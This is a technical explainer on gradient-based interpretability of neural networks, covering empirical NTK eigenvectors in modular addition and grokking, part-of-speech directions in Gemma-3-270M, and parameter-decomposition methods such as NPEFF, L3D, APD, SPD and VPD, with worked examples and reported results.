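Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. With p = 29, the numbers run from 0 to 28, so 20 + 15 = 6. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, using 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The input has 58 entries, 29 for each number, with a 1 in the entries for a and b and zeros elsewhere. Each hidden unit's activation function squares its input.

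Earlier work established how such a network solves the task. The weights into a hidden unit form periodic waves over the values of a and b, so the unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the total. Since 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), squaring creates waves in the sum a + b and the difference a − b. The output weights combine the units so that the sum waves reinforce each other at the correct answer, while the difference waves cancel. These waves, called Fourier features, have 14 distinct frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, so there are 28 waves in each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

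The kernel's eigenvalues fell steeply after the 56th and again after the 112th, as expected for two groups of two families each. Lin measured how much of each family lies in the space spanned by a group of eigenvectors, on a scale where 28 is a perfect match. The first 56 eigenvectors scored about 27.5 for the waves in a and in b, and the next 56 scored about 26.5 for the waves in a + b and a − b. A random group of that size would score about 1.9. In the layerwise kernels, the single-number group appeared in the first layer, while the sum-and-difference group was clearest with both layers included.

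These overlaps show that the eigenvectors separate functions of a or b alone from functions of the sum or difference, but they don't single out waves. Any function of a that averages zero over the 29 hours is a combination of the 28 waves in a, so a family's space is the space of all such functions. Features like "a is 7", shifted to average zero, would therefore give the same overlap. Lin recovered individual waves by rotating the eigenvectors within each group to sort them by smoothness around the clock, but sorting all the functions of a this way produces waves whatever the network has learned.

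Another problem is that the difference waves appear in the kernel as prominently as the sum waves, even though they cancel before reaching the output and so don't affect the trained network's answers. A small weight change that upset the cancellation would make the output depend on a − b, so these directions get large tangent responses.

Lin also showed how one might interpret a direction without a list of candidate features, by searching for inputs that raise its score. Starting from random noise, Lin repeatedly adjusted the input to increase the score for a direction matched to a wave in b. Because the score is proportional to the tangent response, each adjustment followed the input map. The input ended up with k peaks in the 29 slots for b, where k was the wave's frequency. This result was easy to interpret, but Lin had already used the clock's symmetry to rotate the directions into separate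 waves, and the network never receives such patterns as input.

### What is there before training

The single-number group is already present at random initial weights. The gradient for one layer is a column vector times a row vector, δaᵀ, where a holds the values arriving at the layer and δ holds the sensitivities. The dot product of two such gradients is the dot product of their a vectors times the dot product of their δ vectors. For the first layer, a is the input itself, and two inputs have a dot product of 2 if they are the same pair, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. The first layer's kernel entry is therefore zero for any two pairs that share no number in the same position, regardless of the weights.

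At random weights, the nonzero entries are also about the same for every hour on the clock. Moving every a or every b forward by one hour leaves the kernel nearly unchanged, so its eigenvectors are approximately waves. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a network about to learn multiplication, or random labels, would start with the same group. Lin suggests that one might have predicted the use of Fourier features from the initial kernel. It seems safer to say that the input format and the complete grid of examples guarantee this group, so its presence is no evidence of learning. The sum-and-difference group is much better evidence because it appears only during training. Computing the kernel before training is therefore a useful control for any network.

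Training produces sparse waves in quite different architectures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared two multilayer networks with different nonlinear steps and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with one run of each. All three learned number representations concentrated on a few frequencies. The initial weights influence which frequency each unit adopts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified version of training that frequencies compete within each unit, and that the winner is usually the one that starts strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right components, and instead traces the waves to the distribution of the training data.

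The data also affect which eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows this for a network with no nonlinear steps. Suppose the examples form two clusters in perpendicular directions, equally far from the origin, and 90% of them belong to one cluster. Apart from a constant that both share, the large cluster's direction has nine times the eigenvalue of the small one's. The paper's experiments with nonlinear networks used digit images in which 95% of one class, and only 5% of the other, had a small patch in the corner. Pictures of the features showed that the leading ones focused on the patch. A leading eigenvector can therefore reflect a common but accidental pattern in the dataset. The network may well rely on that pattern, as these networks did, but a large eigenvalue doesn't make the feature a good guide to the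 task.

### Grokking

In modular addition, the sum-and-difference group appears when the network learns to answer examples it wasn't trained on. Networks on this task often reach 100% accuracy on their training examples while failing on all others, then suddenly learn to answer the others too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. In Lin's network, it happened around epoch 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the second drop in the eigenvalues appeared at the same time. The two also coincided for clocks with 19, 23 and 31 hours.

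The jump occurred in the eigenvalues, but the eigenvectors had begun to line up with the sum and difference waves well before epoch 90, and their alignment kept improving afterwards. Someone watching only for a new gap in the eigenvalues would miss this early development, although measuring it requires knowing which features to look for.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer an explanation based on weight decay. They consider networks whose output grows by a factor of 2^D when all the weights double, trained with squared error. Once such a network has fitted its training data, weight decay prevents it from fitting them perfectly. With a fixed kernel, the share of the correct answer still missing along an eigenvector is

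Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where Λ is the eigenvalue and λ is the strength of the weight decay, suitably scaled. If Dλ is 0.02, a direction with eigenvalue 1 is missing about 2% of its target, while a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 is missing 67%. The remaining error keeps pushing on the weights and can raise the eigenvalues of the weak directions the task needs, while weight decay shrinks the kernel as a whole. Generalisation arrives when the needed directions become strong enough. The theory assumes that correcting the error along a direction strengthens that direction, which matches what Pracher and colleagues observed but doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

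The test used a network trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Wave patterns in the kernel kept sharpening between 3,000 and 20,000 training updates, even though training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. Across an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of the two settings, as predicted. According to the paper, linear models with fixed features show the same timing, so the continued change in the kernel is better evidence that features were still developing.

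### A one-layer Transformer

A Transformer trained on modular addition uses only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run, so matching them is a more demanding test than matching all 14. In the run that Lin describes in most detail, the model used two frequencies, so a perfect overlap with their cosines and sines was 4. The five leading eigenvectors for the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into output scores, had an overlap of 3.97 with the waves in a + b. The next four had an overlap of 3.92 with the waves in a and b. Random directions had overlaps between 0.10 and 0.14. The overlap with the waves in a + b grew smoothly through training, and fastest around the time grokking began.

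Four other runs gave weaker matches, and the match for the waves in a + b fell with test accuracy:

| Test accuracy | Frequencies used | Overlap with waves in a + b | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 of 4 | 99% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 of 8 | 80% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 of 6 | 71% |
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 of 8 | 55% |

Lin suspects that the weaker runs had not finished training, which fits the pattern. These runs also generally lacked sharp gaps in their eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues alone gave no clear cutoff for how many eigenvectors to include. Lin chose the cutoff using the known number of frequencies.

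Lin's formulas also show that the unembedding kernel involves no gradients from later layers, because no layers follow the unembedding. For each output, the kernel is the table of dot products between the network's final hidden vectors. Its eigenvectors are the result of running principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, without the usual step of subtracting the average. The kernel for the matrix just before it, which writes the result of the network's multilayer block, is the same kind of table for the block's hidden units, times constants. The impressive overlaps for these two matrices therefore describe activations, and a researcher could have found them without computing a kernel. The kernels of earlier matrices do include information about what later layers respond to.

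### Grammar in a small language model

Lin's most realistic experiment uses Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model with 18 layers and about 270 million parameters. Lin collected 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each passage is 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The passages are labelled by the part of speech of the word that comes next, with 128 for each of eight parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The label matches both the next word in the story and the word the model predicts. A high score for "noun" therefore means that the model is about to produce a noun, not that the passage contains one.

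The model scores 262,144 possible next tokens, so the flattened kernel for this experiment would have about 268 million rows and as many columns, which is too large to store. Lanczos iteration finds the leading eigenvectors without storing the kernel. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by K, removes any overlap with the vectors it has already collected, and repeats. Multiplying by K magnifies the parts of a vector that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so combinations of the collected vectors soon approximate the leading eigenvectors well, and a small matrix is enough to extract them. Each multiplication by K takes one backpropagation pass, for Jᵀ, and one forward-mode pass, for J.

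Lin also shortened the vectors by working with the final hidden layer, whose 640 values a fixed matrix W turns into the 262,144 scores. W factors as QS, where Q preserves lengths and S is 640 by 640. Using S times the hidden vector in place of the scores gives a kernel with 655,360 rows and the same nonzero eigenvalues, and Q converts its eigenvectors into those of the full kernel. Each eigenvector still contains a 640-number vector for each passage. Lin found that these vectors lie mostly along a single direction and kept each passage's coordinate on it. Up to scale, this coordinate is the tangent response of one fixed combination of the outputs.

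Even with these reductions, large datasets require a lot of computation. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that a full kernel for a standard image network on 1.3 million photographs would have about 1.7 trillion entries. They replaced the dataset with a small synthetic one, which cut the number of gradients needed by a factor of 20 to 100 and preserved most of the kernel's structure in their image experiments.

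For Gemma, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors at each layer, using only the matrix that writes the output of the layer's multilayer block, and compared them with 25 PCA directions from the layer's activations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the feature scores higher than a random passage without it. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For each feature, Lin picked the best direction on half of the passages and measured it on the other half. The full list has 14 features, including these:

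| Feature of the next word | Best eNTK direction | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eNTK direction did better than PCA on every feature except third person, by an average of 0.034 over all 14 features. In three repeats with other passages, PCA did better on zero, three and two features. Across all four sets of passages, the eNTK direction did better in 49 of 55 comparisons, so its advantage is probably real but modest.

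The advantage is harder to interpret. Each winner was the best of 450 directions, chosen using labels. Testing on fresh passages prevents lucky choices from inflating the scores, but the result still shows only that the 450 include a good noun direction. Finding it without labels would require reading the top passages for each direction, and anyone with labels could instead train a classifier on the activations, which would be a tougher comparison than PCA. Lin chose PCA because it works with little data, and considered 65,000 tokens too few to train a sparse autoencoder, the more usual tool for splitting activations into features.

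The two methods also started from different activations. PCA used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The kernel multiplies similarities between the hidden units of the multilayer block by similarities between gradients from later layers. The kernel's advantage could come from the gradients or from the hidden units alone, and running PCA on those hidden units would help to distinguish these explanations. The balanced sample may have helped both methods, since it makes part of speech one of the main differences between the passages, and Lim and colleagues' result suggests that leading eigenvectors would reflect such a division.

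Lin describes all these findings as correlational. By the definition of the tangent response, a small step along v changes the outputs in proportion to the scores. Lin hasn't shown that a larger step along the noun direction, or removing it from the weights, would change how Gemma handles nouns without affecting its other predictions.

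## How are parameter directions learned, and how is each one located in the data?

The kernel's eigenvectors follow from a fixed formula, which forces their parameter directions to be perpendicular. Features in a real network may share weights, in which case their directions need not be perpendicular. Several methods published since 2023 learn their directions by optimisation, requiring that a few directions account for each example. Some split up each example's gradients or its sensitivity to the weights, and others split up the weights themselves. Each method has its own score for a direction's presence in an example, and these scores don't all mean the same thing.

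### Splitting an example's sensitivity

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, start from the per-example Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions on one example are to its weights. Suppose the model gives each possible answer y a probability p(y|x), and let g_y be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the parameters. The matrix is

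F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ

If the weights move by a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities is about ½ δᵀF(x)δ. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Multiplying out the formula connects it to the tangent response:

δᵀF(x)δ = Σ_y p(y|x) (g_y·δ)²

Each g_y·δ is the tangent response of one answer's log-probability along δ, so the Fisher matrix gives the average squared response over all the answers. The unsquared responses always average to zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and a step that raises some of them must lower others.

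For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" with probability σ(w·x), where σ is the sigmoid function, w = (0, 0) and x = (3, 1). Both answers have probability ½. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to w is (1.5, 0.5) for "yes" and (−1.5, −0.5) for "no", so the responses along v = (0, 1) are 0.5 and −0.5, and their average square is 0.25. A step of 0.1 along v should therefore change the prediction by a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00125. Computing the divergence directly gives the same figure to three significant digits.

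Matena and Raffel's method, NPEFF, approximates every example's Fisher matrix with a shared set of parameter directions h_j:

F(x_i) ≈ Σ_j W_ij h_j h_jᵀ, with every W_ij at least zero

The coefficient W_ij is the presence score of direction j on example i. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the scores and adjusting the directions. No score can be negative, so one direction can't cancel another. An example can have high scores on several directions at once. Earlier researchers clustered examples by their gradients, which assigns each example to a single group even when several parts of the model influence the prediction.

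Before fitting, Matena and Raffel scale all the Fisher matrices to the same size so that a few atypical examples with very large matrices don't dominate. A high score therefore reflects the pattern of an example's sensitivity, not its amount. They can't store the full matrices, because a model with billions of parameters would need quintillions of entries for each example. Instead, they keep only the gradients and compress each one to between 8,192 and 16,192 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. The learned directions belong to this compressed space, and recovering the actual weight changes requires assuming that each direction involves relatively few weights.

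The revised paper applies NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four text tasks. In a set of trivia questions, the top examples for one direction were all questions about the year somebody died. Human evaluators found a common theme in the top examples of 90% of the directions for this task, and of 78% for a task of sorting questions by topic. They found themes in 1% and 3% of randomly assembled groups, respectively.

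Matena and Raffel then moved the weights along the directions. On the trivia questions, predictions for a direction's top examples changed about 45 times as much as those for random examples. On the other three tasks, they changed between 12 and 22 times as much. Matena and Raffel moved the weights both ways along each direction and reported the larger ratio, which slightly inflates the results. General sensitivity doesn't explain the ratios, because the top examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than the random ones.

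The researcher chooses how many directions NPEFF learns. Choosing a larger number tends to split a direction for a general behaviour into several for special cases of it. Whether a direction covers "questions about years" or only "questions about years of death" therefore depends partly on this choice.

### Splitting gradients

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), the method that Chrisman and colleagues used on the toy network with five features, learns directions that can rebuild gradients. It needs a single gradient for each example, even if the network has many outputs. For this, it pairs each example x_i with another example chosen at random, takes the other example's output y_r as a reference, and computes

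∇_θ D(f(x_i;θ), y_r)

where D measures the divergence between the two outputs. The gradient shows how the weights would have to move to push the first output towards or away from the second. Chrisman and colleagues considered using the average output as the reference, but an average may not resemble anything the network really produces.

L3D learns two matrices. V_in turns a gradient into one number for each direction, and V_out turns these numbers back into a gradient. Between these two steps, L3D keeps the 10% of numbers with the largest absolute values in each batch of examples and sets the rest to zero. It adjusts both matrices to reduce the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients. The columns of V_out, each scaled to length 1, are the learned parameter directions.

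The presence score, which Chrisman and colleagues call the impact, is

I_k(x_i) = average over references y_r of |V_in,k · ∇_θ D(f(x_i;θ), y_r)|

where V_in,k is row k of V_in. This is close to a tangent response but differs in two ways. The score uses a row of V_in, while an intervention moves the weights along a column of V_out, and nothing forces the two to match. It also depends on how unusual the example's output is. For the squared unit at (3, 1), which has an output of 9, suppose that D is half the squared difference and that the row of V_in is (0, 1). A reference output of 8 gives a score of 1 × 6 = 6, but a reference of 1 gives 8 × 6 = 48. Averaging over many references makes the score more stable, but an example whose output is far from most others will still tend to score highly on many directions.

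Chrisman and colleagues tried the method on toy networks with known parts and then on single blocks of two real models. The error is the size of the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients, relative to the size of the original:

| Network | Directions | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs 5 features through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% |
| Computes 10 weighted sums of 10 features through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% |
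| Squares each of 5 inputs | 5 | 32% |
| TinyStories language model, one attention block | 100 | 40% |
| MobileNetV3 image model, one convolutional block | 100 | 23% |

Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are active together, which is hard to avoid with only two hidden units. The network that computes weighted sums is a harder test of whether directions can overlap, because the weights leading to each output have to serve all ten features. L3D still learned one direction for each feature, and the coefficients of the sums recovered from these directions matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. In another toy network, 30 features switched on and off in groups of five, and L3D learned a direction for each group.

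The squaring network has four hidden layers and a smooth nonlinear step, so the effects of small weight changes may not predict the effects of large ones. L3D again learned one direction for each input. Much of the 32% error probably comes from the 10% rule, which allows an average of half a direction per example when there are five directions. Adding directions reduced the error.

Moving the weights along one of these directions mainly changed the matching output. A long enough step also affected the other outputs, but far less. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along several directions at once, the outputs changed mostly independently. In the five-feature network, a long enough step could completely switch off a feature's computation. Lin's kernel experiments did not include selective interventions like these, but Chrisman and colleagues tested them only in networks with a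 few dozen features at most.

In the real models, Chrisman and colleagues mostly looked at the top examples for each direction. For the language model, they also listed the next-word scores with the largest tangent responses, ignoring sign. One direction had its highest impact on the word "Thank" at the start of a line of dialogue, where it most affected the score for "you". Most of the language model's 100 directions seemed to have a role of this kind. For the image model, the top photographs suggested animal faces, colours, backgrounds and objects, but many directions were hard to interpret, and 40% never contributed to any reconstruction. The image model had lower reconstruction error than the language model, so low error evidently doesn't guarantee interpretable directions.

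Chrisman and colleagues suspected that some of the unclear directions picked out particular shapes, which one can't see by looking at whole photographs, and suggested using pixel attribution to find them. A presence score ranks photographs but doesn't show where in them the feature lies. If the top photographs for a direction all show dogs on grass, the direction might respond to ears, fur or the grass itself. To investigate with the input map, one can take a column of V_out as v, choose one of the affected outputs, and differentiate its tangent response with respect to the pixels. Differentiating the impact score directly would be less useful because the divergence, like the squared-error loss discussed earlier, would mix in the ordinary input gradient, which is the same for every direction.

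### Splitting the weights themselves

A set of directions can reconstruct gradients without summing to the network's parameters, θ. Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), learns parameter components P_1, P_2 and so on that should sum to θ. Each component has an entry for every parameter in the network.

Many sets of vectors have the right sum, so APD adds two requirements. A few components should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning its matrices have low rank. For each training input, APD scores the components, adds the highest-scoring ones together into a smaller network, and trains this network to match the original network's output. The researcher chooses in advance how many components to keep.

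APD computes the score for each direction P_c from gradients. For each output, it takes the dot product of the parameter gradient with P_c, which is the tangent response along P_c, and then combines these values across outputs into one number. The length of P_c matters here because removing P_c from the network changes the weights by exactly −P_c, so the negative of the tangent response is a first-order estimate of the resulting change in the output.

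APD recovered the expected parts of several toy networks. In one with 40 features and 10 hidden units, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the true weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 6% too short. Another network computed 100 functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons, so each neuron contributed to several functions. APD learned a component for each function. Removing half of the components usually had little effect on the output, as long as the ones for the active inputs were kept. However, some components also partly computed a second function, and removing them caused errors whenever the input for that function was active.

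Braun and colleagues considered the gradient scores a likely source of trouble. Suppose one component supplies the entire input of 10 to a sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope there is only about 0.000045, so the tangent response along the component is about 0.00045. Removing the component would lower the output from nearly 1 to 0.5, a change over a thousand times larger than the estimate. APD would probably leave the component out of the smaller network, even though the output depends on it completely. Attention can saturate in the same way when a head puts nearly all its weight on one word.

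### Replacing gradients with ablation

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced APD's gradient scores with ablation, which means removing part of a network and checking whether the output changes. They also objected that each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, and that APD works only if the researcher correctly guesses how many components an input uses.

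Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c r_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, r_c, and writes along another, u_c, like the rank-one directions whose tangent response factors into (δ·u)(r·a). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate features that share dimensions. A mechanism that spans several ranks or layers appears as several subcomponents, which the researcher has to group afterwards.

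The presence score is the causal importance g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means any fraction of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the output, and a score of 1 means all of it has to stay. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs of the network, so SPD trains a tiny auxiliary network for each subcomponent to predict its score from r_c·a, the dot product of the layer's input and the direction the subcomponent reads.

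For each training input, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 might keep 45% of its strength on one run and 90% on the next. SPD trains the weakened network to match the original network's output, while a penalty pushes all the importances towards zero. Without the penalty, the auxiliary networks could give every subcomponent an importance of 1, and none would be weakened.

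The random strengths matter because the effects of ablations can cancel out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, as if neither mattered, while removing only one shifts it by 5. SPD samples many combinations, so it can give a low score only to subcomponents that can be removed in any combination with little effect on the output.

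SPD recovered the toy networks more accurately than APD, with average cosine similarities of 1.000 to three decimal places and lengths off by about 1%. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split the matrix after the neurons into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that nearly always acted together, which suggests that the matrix is a single mechanism that passes on the results of all the functions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute APD's result to a poor choice for the number of components to keep. SPD is also sensitive to its settings. In their experiments, too strong a penalty made SPD split this matrix into roughly one piece per function, although the importances then fell well below 1 and the output no longer matched.

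### Which word uses the component

In a language model, a presence score has to show where in the text a component matters as well as whether it matters. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point out that SPD's auxiliary networks can't always do this. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is more relevant than the first to what the model does at "manager". But if both produce the same match r_c·a, SPD has to assign the component the same importance at both. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer, so that the predicted importance at one word can depend on the other words.

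One test used a two-layer network and a task with a known solution. A marker token appears twice in a sequence, once at a random position and once at the end, and the network has to output the token that followed the first marker. The first layer records, at the token after the marker, that the marker comes just before it. The second layer uses this record to find that token from the final marker and copy it. The importances matched this account closely. In the second layer, for instance, the subcomponent that searches for the token was important only at the final marker, and the one that makes a token findable was important only at the token to copy. The decomposition's outputs matched the original network's almost perfectly, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably, so it may carry out the first step somewhat differently.

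Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, using two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model sharply reduced the probability of the right sport, with little effect on a set of other facts. The edited model could still output "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

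In the first layer, the presence score comes close to locating the feature in the input, because the layer's input vectors still mostly represent individual words. In later layers, the vector at each position combines information from many earlier words, so the score locates the feature much less accurately.

### How far the methods have scaled

The largest full decomposition so far, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026), splits 24 matrices of a four-layer language model into 38,912 subcomponents. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The decomposition leaves out the tables that convert words to vectors and back. About 10,000 of the subcomponents were ever important, and on average 205 of these (about 2%) were important at any one position in a text.

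The method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) adds a stricter ablation test. Random ablation strengths test typical combinations but can miss rare ones that change the output a lot, so VPD also uses gradients to search for the strengths that change it most. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on too many inputs, since a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms.

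Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the decomposed model predicts text when they weaken the subcomponents in different ways. They also reported how much of the original training it took to reach the same prediction loss, for which lower is better:

| Strength of the subcomponents | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
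| Random, between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Equal to importance | 2.99 | 9% |

With every subcomponent cut to its predicted importance, the model is only as good as the original was after 9% of its training. The gap in loss is small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of computation. The important subcomponents therefore account for much of what the model does but miss many of the refinements it learned later.

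Some combinations of subcomponents with zero importance can't be removed together without damaging the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for such combinations, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every possible attack. Even so, an importance of zero means only that the model can usually do without the subcomponent.

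The number of active subcomponents seems to come from the model, not from the researcher's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many available subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders, a common method for splitting activations, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the number available. NPEFF's directions also split when researchers request more of them. VPD resists splitting because its unimportant subcomponents can switch back on at random. If it divided one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important, the others would distort the output when they switched back on.

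Many subcomponents have clear top examples. In the second layer, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another to words about time. But top examples don't help with a subcomponent that is active on almost every token. Two subcomponents in the same layer, important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, together direct attention to recent words. Bushnaq and colleagues found this by measuring how the pair interacts at different distances in the text, then confirmed it by removing one of them, which greatly reduced attention to nearby words.

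### Decomposing only part of a model

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation required by decomposing only the parts of a model that handle a chosen kind of input. If the usual method is run on just a few examples, their activations cover only a small part of the space that the model uses. A subcomponent can then point anywhere outside that part without affecting the fit, and removing it may disrupt unrelated text. To prevent this, they train on two streams of data. On the chosen inputs, a few subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, a catch-all component holding the remainder of each matrix also stays on.

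After smaller tests, they applied the method to the same four-layer model, with CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, as the chosen input. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language tested.

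Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word vectors, and chose two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers nearly always complete these lines with "np" and "pd". They found 248 subcomponents, and removing the ones specific to either line erased that line's completion while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they decomposed the model using only the two lines, without ordinary text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents caused heavy side effects. This casts some doubt on what Christensen and Smith's two sentences isolated, although their edits left other facts mostly intact.

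In a more demanding experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions u between the subcomponents for "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", leaving the read directions r unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of ordinary code. Its predictions barely changed on most other text, even in unrelated places where it had predicted "np" or "pd". The training never optimises for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that the read and write directions correspond to real steps in the computation.

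Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are probably among the easiest things to isolate. If a model has several ways of doing the same thing, the method may also find one and leave the others in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe their largest model as tiny compared with frontier models, and estimate that fully decomposing a frontier model would require several orders of magnitude more scale.

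In the CSS experiment, one subcomponent is important on indentation in CSS but not in Python. The spaces themselves can be identical, so the difference must come from the surrounding code. The score peaks on the spaces and doesn't show which earlier words identified the text as CSS.

Finding those words requires a derivative with respect to the input, and the learned importances make this awkward. Cao and colleagues define a subcomponent's contribution at a position as g(r·a), its importance times its match with the layer's input. By the product rule, the gradient of this contribution is

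g ∇_x(r·a) + (r·a) ∇_x g

The first term shows which words affect the match. The second depends on the auxiliary network that predicts g, which isn't part of the language model. It would show which words raise the predicted importance, but those may not be the words the language model uses. The tangent response (δ·u)(r·a) avoids this problem because δ comes from the language model itself. But δ can be close to zero where the model is saturated, the weakness that led researchers to replace gradients with ablation.

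## Which pixels make particular filters responsible for an error?

The decomposition methods learn parameter directions that apply across many inputs. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) instead started from a single mistake and tried to find which parts of an image classifier were responsible and which pixels were involved. The parts they studied are convolutional filters, small blocks of weights that a network slides across an image or an earlier layer's output to detect a local pattern such as an edge or a texture.

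### Scoring the filters

Take an image x with correct label y, and let L be the loss. The first step is to compute the size of the loss gradient for each parameter, |∂L/∂θ_i|. The second is to average these sizes over the n_k weights in each filter k:

s̄_k = (1/n_k) Σ_i |∂L/∂θ_i|, summing over the weights in filter k

These averages are generally larger in early layers. Levin and colleagues suggest three reasons: early filters respond to edges and textures that nearly every image contains, there are fewer of them, and their effects accumulate through the later layers. Ranking filters by s̄_k would therefore tend to pick out the same early filters for every image. To find filters that are unusual for this image, the third step compares each average with its mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k over a validation set:

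ŝ_k = (s̄_k − μ_k) / σ_k

For example, if a filter's average gradient is usually about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and it is 0.03 on this image, the filter scores 4. The full list of scores is the image's parameter saliency profile. The network must not have trained on the validation images, because its gradients on training examples are close to zero. The 2021 version of the method took the absolute value of the difference, so a filter with an unusually small gradient could also score highly. The conference version, by Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), dropped this step.

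Misclassified images had higher scores on average than correctly classified ones, which Levin and colleagues take as a sign that the salient filters are the malfunctioning ones. This is weak evidence because the loss is usually larger on a misclassified image, and a larger loss tends to produce larger gradients. The difference would probably appear even if the error did not come from any particular part of the network.

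### From the filters to the pixels

The next step is to find which pixels affect the scores of the most salient filters. Levin and colleagues choose the top ten, multiply their entries in the profile by 100, and leave the others alone. They then measure the cosine distance D between the original profile ŝ and this boosted profile s′, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The map is the size of the gradient of this distance with respect to each pixel, with s′ held fixed:

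map = |∇_x D(ŝ(x, y), s′)|

Suppose a network has only two filters and its profile is (3, 4). Boosting the first filter gives the target profile, (300, 4). The distance between the two profiles is about 0.39, and its derivatives with respect to the two original scores are about −0.127 and 0.095. Raising the first score therefore brings the profile closer to the target, while raising the second moves it further away. Raising both in proportion, say to (3.3, 4.4), leaves the distance unchanged. The map therefore marks pixels that would change the chosen filters' scores relative to all the others.

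The chain rule shows how this relates to the input map. Let c_k be the derivative of the distance with respect to the score ŝ_k, and define a parameter direction v whose entry for weight i in filter k is

v_i = c_k · sign(∂L/∂θ_i) / (σ_k n_k)

Then

∇_x D = ∇_x [∇_θ L(x, y; θ)·v], with v held fixed

This is the mixed derivative of the loss multiplied by v, so the pixel map is the absolute value of an input map for the loss. The directions from the kernel and decomposition methods are the same for every input, but the signs, choice of filters and numbers c_k that make up v all depend on the image and its label. Two images with the same ten salient filters still have different directions, so their maps need not show the same feature. To check whether they do, one could compute the input map on the second image using v from the first.

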